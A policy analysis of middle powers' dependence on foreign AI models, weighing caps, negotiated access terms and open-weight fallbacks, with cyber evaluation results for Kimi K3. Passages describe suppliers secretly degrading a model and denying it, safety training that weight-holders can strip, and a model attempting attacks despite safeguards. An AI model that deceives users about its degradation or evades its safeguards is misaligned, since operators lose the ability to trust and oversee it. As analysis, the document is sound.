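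There is also a case for acting early, because it is cheaper to set a limit before agencies build on foreign models than to make them rebuild afterwards. Silva points out that a policy for sovereign cloud services has to replace systems that public bodies already use, whereas their use of generative AI is still limited. But a Commission report that Silva cites found that administrations sometimes favour technology companies that already supply them, so an agency with an American cloud is likely to get an American model too. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have more than 70 percent of the European cloud market.

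### When armed forces rely on a foreign model

*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) made the military case less than two weeks before the suspension. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service in the area. Nearly four years later the American company Planet Labs said it would withhold satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Customers could do very little about either decision.

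Gupta also describes a "soft kill switch". A supplier could keep providing access but slow a model's answers, make them less accurate or provide an older version, and then deny having done so. Gupta gives no example of this happening to an army. Forces could detect some of these changes by running the same test questions every day, but the tests would not show that an ally was getting a better version. The model would also refuse whatever its developer trained it to refuse, and an army may discover a refusal only when it needs the answer.

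A supplier's government is most likely to interfere with an army's use of a model when the army is fighting in a way that government dislikes, which is also when the army needs the model most. A hospital is no more likely to lose its model on a busy day than on a quiet one, because its needs are unrelated to American foreign policy. For the army, multiplying the average probability of interference by the average harm therefore understates the risk.

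Arms buyers have long faced some of the same dependence. When India bought Rafale fighters, France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. That gives France the kind of power over India that it now objects to the United States holding in AI. But a foreign provider can cut off a hosted model on the day of a political dispute, whereas a buyer can still fly the aircraft it already has.

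Gupta mainly proposes legal remedies, including contracts that forbid suppliers to withdraw service during a conflict and require them to disclose material changes to a model. Such terms would help against an owner like Musk but would do little against a government order, because a supplier usually owes its customer nothing if the law forces it to cut off service. Gupta is also sceptical of national programmes that mainly buy more foreign chips. There is still a strong military case for barring foreign-hosted models from any function that the forces could not do without in wartime. A downloaded model on military servers would meet that limit, although the chips would still be foreign.

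### Reasons that do not need a cut-off

Dependence can weaken a government's bargaining position even if nobody cuts it off. Carney complained that Canada "lacks the leverage to push back". Silva reports that the Commission's latest delay to its technology sovereignty plans came after the American ambassador warned that "protectionist" measures could threaten the trade deal between the United States and the European Union. That threat concerned trade, but Washington could also threaten to cut off American models if a country cannot do without them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the Cohere investment gives the country "a seat at the table", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*. The investment clearly gives Canada some influence over Cohere, but it gives Canada influence over Washington only if Canadian customers could really move to Cohere's models.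 Sean Mullin of the University of Toronto, quoted in HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*, supports having the option but doesn't expect Cohere to replace the American giants.

If the worry is foreign access to sensitive records, it makes sense to bar foreign suppliers from holding any of those records and to set no limit for other data. Carney said that most of the Canadian data used in AI crosses the border or falls under other countries' privacy rules, and American law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Capping American suppliers at half of a health service's records would still leave that half exposed.

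A developer also decides what its model refuses, which facts it puts first, and how well it handles French or Inuktitut. Carney worried about products that "shape Canadian lives without reflecting our values". Limits on foreign suppliers only partly address this. Silva objects that a European logo doesn't make a system serve the public interest, and a domestic company can be just as secretive about its training as a foreign one. A public body has more control over how an open-weight model behaves, whoever made it, because the body can test the model freely and retrain it.

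### Slower adoption and weaker tools

An obvious objection to limiting dependence on foreign AI is that it does certain harm now for an uncertain benefit later. A hospital with a worse model may miss things every day, while foreign suppliers may never cut off access. Advocates of limits can hardly dismiss this objection. Macron said on 3 December that those who adopt AI very quickly will succeed in tomorrow's economy, according to Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté*. Canada's government says the country is among the slowest to adopt AI at scale.

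Carney's answer is that people adopt technology they trust, and that Canadian control will produce trust. That may be true for patients' records, but he offered no evidence in his speech that a model's nationality keeps businesses from adopting it. A better reply is that countries can cap the use of foreign AI without banning it. Wildberger says that sovereignty isn't isolation, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the G7 that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best AI models. A rule that reserves a fifth of a hospital's scans for a second model leaves four-fifths for the best one. For routine work, the weaker tool may be good enough. Silva notes that the European Parliament never considered whether something lighter and cheaper than Anthropic's model could have searched its archive.

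The objection holds where a function needs the best model available. Cyber defence is the hardest case, because it is among the most essential functions and a second-best model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds. Strictly capping the use of foreign models would weaken cyber defence every day to guard against a possible cut-off. It makes more sense to use the foreign model while it is available and limit only how much would stop working without it.

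### What to cap first

Advocates of limiting dependence have different but overlapping priorities. Von der Leyen wants investment to go where the risks of dependence are greatest, according to HotNews.ro's *Urgența situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. Carney has borrowed an order of preference from Canada's defence industry policy. For sovereign capabilities, the government will buy from Canadian firms first, then work with allies, and buy from elsewhere only when those options run out. The European cloud companies mainly want public contracts. Macron wants to reserve part of the capacity of European data centres for European firms, which would cap the share available to everyone else.

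These priorities, together with the test of harm and replacement time, suggest limiting dependence first in military operations and intelligence, and then in government systems that hold sensitive records. Hospitals, power grids and payment systems would follow, but only for tasks that staff could not take over by hand while waiting for a substitute. Drafting letters and searching archives would come last, if at all.

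## The case for accepting dependence on negotiated terms

Most uses of AI fall outside those first priorities, and many officials and companies think a cap would do more harm than good in these cases. They argue that almost every country will depend on others for AI, so each should use the best models it can get and bargain over the terms.

American officials have made this case directly to foreign governments. At a summit in New Delhi in February, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" and called complete self-containment unrealistic for any country (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He advised governments to adopt the best available components quickly while their own companies develop alternatives. Buyers of American systems can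 also keep sensitive data within their borders, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

A country owns the chips it has bought but not the hosted models it uses, and storing its data at home doesn't keep those models running. The United States also has an interest in selling its AI systems to other countries. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default".

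Many European companies agree with Kratsios for their own reasons. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully localised infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable", according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Volvo and Stellantis have also raised concerns. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's CNRS, told Raconteur that businesses will probably resist fully sovereign systems if they expect higher costs or worse performance. Siemens already uses a mix of American, European and Chinese models, which gives it some protection without a legal requirement. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thinks the companies have a point, but notes that the EU isn't proposing to make private firms buy European. Supporters of such a requirement would reply that European suppliers need the demand to become competitive.

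Chatham House treats alignment with the United States or China as a legitimate strategy, which can be the most rational option for a state with acute security threats, little technical capacity or close ties to one of the two. The state gets advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it, but is betting that one superpower will stay willing and able to supply it. Israel's government calls this approach "Collaborative Sovereignty". Erez Askal, who heads its national AI directorate, said that countries build true technological sovereignty through deep alliances and not in isolation, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

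The strength of this case depends heavily on how much worse the alternative model would be, because a fairly small difference in quality can turn a sensible cap into a bad one. In the earlier example, the hospital that sorts urgent scans paid $100,000 a year to run a fifth of them through a domestic model. That was worthwhile if the yearly risk of permanently losing the American model was above about 3 percent. Suppose the domestic model also makes slightly more mistakes, at a cost of $1,000 a day. The cap then costs $465,000 a year, and the risk has to be above 13 percent to justify it. If the danger is only an 18-day suspension, the yearly risk has to be above 77 percent.

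### What tolerable terms would look like

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate standing assurances, like those governments use for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. The two also advise customers to seek notice clauses in their contracts.

Advance notice costs a customer little and can save it a lot. If the hospital had 30 days' warning that it would permanently lose the American model, it could start getting a substitute approved at once. It would then go 60 days without a model instead of 90 and lose $2.4 million instead of $3.6 million. But 30 days' notice of an 18-day suspension would save it nothing, because the substitute would still be awaiting approval when the suspension ended.

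A government that thinks it has found a working cyber weapon is unlikely to leave it online for another month to honour a notice clause. Any realistic clause would have an exception for emergencies, and officials would have applied it to the June suspension. An exemption for allies would therefore be more useful than a notice period. Australian researchers asked for one the day after the order, in the *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026). Such an exemption looks practical as long as it covers named institutions, since officials could presumably have added allied hospitals or cyber agencies to their list of trusted partners for Mythos.

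Defence supply agreements are a limited model for AI because they settle who comes first in a shortage but don't stop either government from refusing to export. The United States has non-binding Security of Supply Arrangements with allies, and India became the eighteenth partner in 2024. Each side agrees to help the other's defence orders get priority. If the Pentagon supports an Indian order, the Commerce Department can authorise a rating that moves it up an American factory's queue. In return, Indian companies voluntarily promise to make reasonable efforts to prioritise American orders. A similar arrangement for AI could help a country get scarce chips, but it wouldn't have restored Fable.

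The best-known safeguard in energy is a stockpile, which doesn't depend on the supplier's promises. After the oil embargo of 1973, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose net importers must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They also agreed to share oil in a severe shortage. Countries can't stockpile a hosted model's future answers as they can oil. Woodward and Rogoyski propose fallback purchase rights, which might come close to a stockpile if they let a state buy a copy of the weights when hosted access ended. A developer would probably resist selling the weights of its best model, and its government could forbid the transfer anyway.

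This last problem also affects deals with companies. Chatham House suggests that states with a valuable specialism could trade it for guaranteed long-term access to a developer's models. Such a deal, like any supplier contract, wouldn't override an export order, so protection against such an order has to come from the government that could issue it.

### What the UAE and Qatar obtained

The United Arab Emirates is Chatham House's main example of alignment from a position of strength, because it could offer capital, energy and a useful location. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved it out of an export-control group that included China and Yemen and began treating it like European countries, South Korea and India. Its leading AI company, G42, can buy chips freely for at least nine months, and American companies building data centres there no longer need licences for their chips. These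 details come from *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

The UAE gave a lot in return. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. It also carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran during the American war there. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. The national-security adviser who controls G42, along with others, had earlier agreed to put $500 million into a Trump family cryptocurrency business, though the White House denies any conflict of interest. Few other states could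 offer as much, and some wouldn't want to.

Even these terms mainly cover equipment. Commerce can change its rule again, and the reported terms don't guarantee that a hosted model will stay available. South Korea and India already had the better export status in June, but it didn't protect their users.

Qatar's deal is similar. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres run by American companies. Qatar accepted security requirements, including checks on customers and remote access, and Commerce will monitor compliance. Qatar gains because the chips will be hard to take away once they are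 installed, but two-thirds of them could be in data centres whose operators are subject to American law.

The administration also has a programme for selling complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. By 17 November it had chosen the first 33, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Sellers may get faster licence reviews and help with federal finance, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. A faster licence speeds up delivery but doesn't guarantee continued supply. But the programme favours markets where American involvement could influence a choice between American and Chinese technology, so a credible Chinese option may give a buyer some leverage in negotiations.

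### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the main American alliance for AI supply chains. Helberg launched it in December 2025 with seven countries, which signed a non-binding declaration, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the European Union, according to The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*. A wider group signed a statement on AI opportunity that month. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

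The table lists the passages that come closest to promising access. They are from the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* and the full text of the San Francisco Declaration in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

| Text | Signatories | Closest wording to a promise of access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7, later 24 | "we will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology |
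| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Signatories "intend to work together" to expand access to compute and advance innovation in models |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" |

None of these guarantees access to a model. The first comes closest, but it promises only an effort and doesn't define a trusted partner. None of the three sets criteria for cutting off a partner or provides for notice, consultation before a restriction, or a remedy afterwards.

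The San Francisco Declaration is mostly about keeping technology away from adversaries. Its signatories agreed to work together to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications networks and energy systems, and "sensitive technologies", including software and knowledge, whose theft, illicit transfer or misuse could threaten their security. A model that is very good at hacking could plausibly count as a sensitive technology, so American officials might even cite the declaration to support another restriction.

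The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department's accompanying note proposes five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- AI adoption in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

Continued access to models is not the stated subject of any of the groups, though the security and resilience group could take it up. Business Today reports that Helberg expects members to share information about where supply chains need diversifying. This would be useful for minerals and chips.

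EU countries had objected beforehand to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The final text has a footnote noting that "superintelligence" means artificial intelligence for some participants. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission didn't sign on the day, but The Tribune reported that they were expected to sign the following week.

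Membership did not guarantee access to American models in June. Governments signed the opportunity statement on 25 June, while the United States was still barring their citizens from both Anthropic models. When The National asked about this, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The next day, Washington restored access to Mythos only for selected American organisations.

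India left the same summit with a spoken assurance. Its IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said American officials had told him that access to technology, once provided, would not be cut off (Deccan Chronicle, *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). Read literally, the assurance wouldn't cover a new model that India had never received, and in early July India was still asking for Mythos. A lawyer quoted in Ojasvi Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) wanted India to refuse "discretionary access" and ask for the treatment that allies get, or at least a transparent framework.

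Pax Silica members may also have to stay out of some other initiatives. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint European and Asian project. Reuters couldn't establish whether the letter would be sent. If it were, members would accept a fairly firm restriction in return for a promise to try.

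Pax Silica still has some value to its members. Brookings thinks it can make them more resilient to Chinese pressure, and Bean defends it in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* despite criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States. Members could also use its existing working groups to ask for the missing terms.

### Whether mutual dependence protects access

Supporters of accepting dependence can reply that formal guarantees matter less than interests. The United States needs chip-printing machines from ASML in the Netherlands and chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Brookings also lists memory, wafers and optics from South Korea, Japan and other parts of Europe. American AI companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. On this view, Washington won't cut off its partners because doing so would hurt the United States too.

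The June order is a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean users lost access to the models at the same time as everyone else, as did users in India, which by industry estimates is Anthropic's second-largest market.

But officials were reacting in a hurry to a security report, not trying to coerce the Netherlands or India, and may not have thought about ASML at all. Mutual dependence could still deter a deliberate threat against one country, a case that didn't arise in June. The prospect of losing foreign revenue may also have helped to end the suspension quickly, but American customers were cut off too, so it is hard to separate the two pressures.

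The two sides' threats also work at different speeds. A hospital loses a hosted model the same evening, whereas a Dutch ban on ASML's exports would do harm over years, including to Europe's own chip supply. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held five days after the order, warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers look elsewhere. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, which published the memo, also found that assurances count for less than mutual leverage while partners don't trust the United States. A country with neither a chokepoint nor a large market has little to bargain with.

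Leverage seems to have helped countries gain access more than keep it. The UAE used its money and military support to obtain chips, which it will keep if relations worsen. No country has yet publicly used its leverage to secure a binding promise about models.

### Whether controls on software fail anyway

Another argument for worrying less about dependence is that a cut-off wouldn't last, because software leaks. The usual precedent is strong encryption, which the United States classified as a munition and restricted from export in the early 1990s. Companies could generally sell foreigners only weakened versions, often with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of these in eight days using spare computing time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

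US export controls didn't keep strong encryption in America. Academics published the methods, and programmers abroad wrote their own software. In 1997 the makers of the encryption program PGP legally exported its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program. American software companies were losing sales and lobbied for change, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

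Woodward and Rogoyski accept that model controls may fail too, but reply that they would fail slowly and that people without access would suffer in the meantime. The history of export controls on encryption supports them. For several years, a shopper in Germany using the export version of an American browser had much weaker protection than an American using the domestic version. The harm outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back to the old export-grade keys.

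A frontier model is also harder to reproduce than encryption software. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, but Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a large frontier model to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If restrictions on access to frontier models fail, the most likely cause is a competitor's open-weight model catching up.

In July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3, the leading Chinese open-weight model, with the best closed models, after switching off the closed models' safeguards. On 41 recent flaws in widely used browser software, the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes at the most severe kind of attack, and Kimi K3 had none. This gap hardly matters for drafting a discharge letter, and cutting off access to closed models for such work would soon fail because users could switch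 to an open model. But a power company searching its own systems for the same flaws would have had to wait for the open models to catch up.

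## The case for using foreign models while keeping a fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski favour a middle course between capping dependence and relying on better terms. They want users to take the best foreign models but keep a second model and the compute to run it as a fallback for when the first becomes unavailable. A power company, for example, can search its systems with the best American model today and still prepare to lose it. A week before the order against Anthropic, the Trump administration gave American national-security agencies similar advice in a presidential memorandum, telling them to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

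### Layers and costs

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, and keeping an open-weight model stored and running on machines in the user's own country. A single government's order is much less likely to stop both suppliers if they are in different countries, and the user can fall back on the stored model if neither hosted service is available. They also want users to regularly test switching models for work that matters to security. With these measures in place, a withdrawal like the one in June would make a service worse but not end it.

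Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls a similar approach hedging. Japan, for example, relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies but also invests in Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House advises governments to insist that the systems they buy work with several suppliers' models, to build independent capacity only in critical areas such as defence, and to set aside money and negotiate alternatives before a crisis.

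Hedging suits countries like Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise to manage a mixture of systems and face no immediate threat to their existence. It may be too demanding for other countries. A ministry can become tied to one supplier without deciding to, as its staff learn the supplier's tools and its records accumulate in the supplier's formats. Chatham House also warns that buying from the United States, China and Europe at once may make all three suspicious, especially in defence. The army of a US ally could hardly send its plans to a service hosted in China, so its fallback would have to be a model on its own servers.

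Woodward and Rogoyski give order-of-magnitude estimates of what a state with little AI capability would pay for the parts it can realistically obtain.

| What the state buys | Indicative cost | Risk it reduces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government or company withdraws a model |
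| Legal control over data, and powers to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages or particular fields | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Independent testing, and staff who can run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Nobody can judge or operate what the state has |

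All of this together could cost less than training one frontier model, but it is worth buying only if the stored model can do the work.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the July 2026 comparison in which Kimi K3 never managed the most severe kind of attack on browser software (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Models also earn credit on the test, ExploitBench, for the earlier stages of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, all from those stages, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June, scored 24 percent.

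The institutes ran a second test on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven.

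The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. Kimi K3's one success therefore suggests that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access, but not that it could defeat a good security team.

The closed American models ran without their safeguards, so an ordinary customer who lost access to one would lose somewhat less than these scores imply. The institutes could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Its overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

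Woodward and Rogoyski note that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model. A power company could probably keep that work going with Kimi K3, but it would be a poor replacement for a model like Mythos in the search for severe new flaws.

### Ordinary work and newer models

Neither test involved summarising a patient's notes or checking an invoice. In a related study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. A model can be further behind overall than it is in hacking, or the other way round. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability matched that of a closed model released four months earlier, but its overall ability matched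 that of one released six months earlier.

The evidence about ordinary work is better. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. In early November, Moonshot AI published the weights of an improved version of Kimi K3, called Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Artificial Analysis ranks it fourth among 215 models in a similar price range on an index that covers office work, coding and science.

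The next table gives some of Moonshot's own test results, published in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The last column gives the best score among the closed models Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best of the three closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about financial documents | OfficeQA Pro v2 | 64.4 | 62.2 |
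| Tasks at a computer's command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Financial research | Frontier Finance | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| Scientific work at the command line | Terminal-Bench-Science | 38.1 | 68.1 |
| Very hard academic questions | HLE-Diamond | 39.4 | 65.8 |
| Exploiting software flaws | ExploitBench | 74.7 | 100 |

An accountant could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro and hardly notice the difference, but a research laboratory would notice. The model's results in real use are slightly weaker than its office scores. ITHome also reports a ranking, based on more than 17,500 long sessions in which people gave models actual tasks, that placed it first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

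*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in time, using one fixed index for all models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. If the best model of early September was good enough for an office's routine work, Kimi K3.1 Pro should be good enough today.

It is less clear that open models are steadily catching up. On Raschka's index, the gap has gone up and down within a range of about two to six months. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in the spring, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The difference between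 that estimate and 93 days may not reflect rapid progress, because CAISI and Raschka used different measures. A sensible plan would assume that the fallback is about six months behind the frontier.

Cyber defence may remain an exception, partly by design. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it didn't want to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. On the company's own test, the published model scored 81.0 percent and a version without these precautions scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If other developers do the same, defenders' fallback models will be weaker at cyber defence, where a second-best model is least adequate.

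### The machines to run it

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators. The cloud company Hyperstack says this is because the model serves requests more efficiently when a large group of chips can exchange data very quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call the weights necessary but not sufficient, and want states to own enough machines to serve a model of that size.

Just getting Kimi K3 to run takes far fewer chips. Moonshot publishes the weights in a compressed format, so the files take up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Hyperstack, the official instructions for one program that runs such models call for at least one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100 chips, which weren't on the supported list, and had it answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software. The company charges $64 an hour for those 32 chips,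 or about $561,000 a year.

One working copy might be enough for a hospital, but a health service with thousands of simultaneous users would need much more. An organization that needs protection against a cut-off should also own the chips or reserve them in its own country, rather than expect to rent them once access is lost.

An organisation could use those chips all year by sending its routine or most sensitive work to the stored model, then stop the routine part in an emergency to make room for urgent tasks. This may also save money. At advertised prices, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 for each cyber task that it and a comparable Anthropic model both solved reliably, compared with $15.17 for the Anthropic model. Daily use would also let staff find out before an emergency which instructions need rewriting and which software won't connect. The hospital that sorts urgent scans would also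 need to get the stored model approved in advance. Otherwise, it would still face 90 days without a usable substitute, however good the model was.

A shared fallback may need the model developer's permission. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the licence lets organisations use Kimi K3 internally without restriction, but a company that sells access to it as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the same condition for the newer model. A hospital running its own copy does not need an agreement, but a national cloud company running one for fifty hospitals might, and would do better to get it before a crisis.

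### What a fallback is worth

The earlier test for exposure limits also works here, with one change: a weaker model usually avoids only part of the loss. Suppose an organisation would lose $1 million a day without its foreign model. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year of an 18-day suspension like the one in June, and expects its fallback to avoid 60 percent of the loss. The most it should pay is then

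0.10 × 18 days × $1 million × 0.60 = $1.08 million a year.

Renting the 32 chips would fit within that budget and leave about half a million dollars for staff, testing and a better guarantee of capacity.

If the organisation never rehearses and its engineers spend the first nine days of the suspension getting the stored model to work, the fallback avoids only 30 percent of the loss. The justified spending falls to $540,000, slightly less than the rent for the chips alone, so the same fallback is no longer worth buying.

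States can use the same arithmetic for a shared facility. A $100 million facility that lasted five years would cost $20 million a year, before electricity and staff. Justifying that would take about 19 organisations like the first one, and the facility would have to serve all of them at once. The 10 percent chance of a suspension is an assumption, and halving it would halve the justified budget.

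### American restrictions on Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that keeps one as a fallback in case it loses access to American models may face objections from the United States. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the dispute that followed. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, urged the administration to base safeguards on what a model can do, who uses it and how, instead of restricting publication. It accepted stricter rules for models that a company in an adversary's jurisdiction controls or operates remotely, but not for copies that Americans host themselves.

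Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The leading developers of closed models didn't sign the original statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Nearly everyone involved had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell products that open models could replace.

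An American ban could stop American cloud companies from running Chinese models and American websites from distributing them, though it couldn't delete a copy in Lisbon. This would affect many foreign users, because even published models of this size usually run on specialised cloud services. Companies that do business in the United States would also have to worry about breaking the law. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that a company subject to American export controls can already risk a violation through the way it uses a Chinese model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing lawfully obtained weights, along with the means to run them. This deals well with the loss of a download site or a cloud host, but it doesn't help a multinational bank whose American branch could be punished for using the weights.

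### Chinese limits on future weights

China may also restrict the supply of its models. On 16 October its government proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of advanced models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions: it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold at the time, but Kimi K3 and three others exceeded the parameter threshold.

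China's draft export controls exempt weights that are already public. They would also not restrict hosted access, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Foreigners could therefore keep using the newest Chinese models over the internet, but China could later cut off that access, and they might not get the downloadable versions that are useful as a fallback. The consultation ran until 15 November. The effect of the controls depends largely on how officials define an export and how freely they grant licences. ChinaTalk found it unclear when publishing weights would count as an export.

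Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing their model weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and hosted access after giving the weights away. But those reasons wouldn't matter if the government refused a licence.

If no more Chinese weights came out, stored copies would keep working but fall further behind each month. The alternatives are weaker. In December, Raschka put Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo could still draft letters and sort documents. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, but doesn't think they end dependence. A country can safely keep using a model it has stored,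 but it still relies on foreign developers for newer ones, and that supply is as uncertain as any other from abroad.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

A closed model's provider watches for misuse, blocks dangerous requests and bans abusive customers. Whoever runs a stored copy has to do this alone. Kimi K3's built-in safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test, and AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. A hospital that switches to it would need filters, logs and strict limits on what the model can change in patients' records, and should set these up before an emergency forces the switch.

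Some users also worry about what a Chinese developer may have put into the model. Scientific American published a warning that such models might secretly send data back to China. Running the model on servers with no outside connection would prevent that, but it wouldn't show whether training had slanted its answers.

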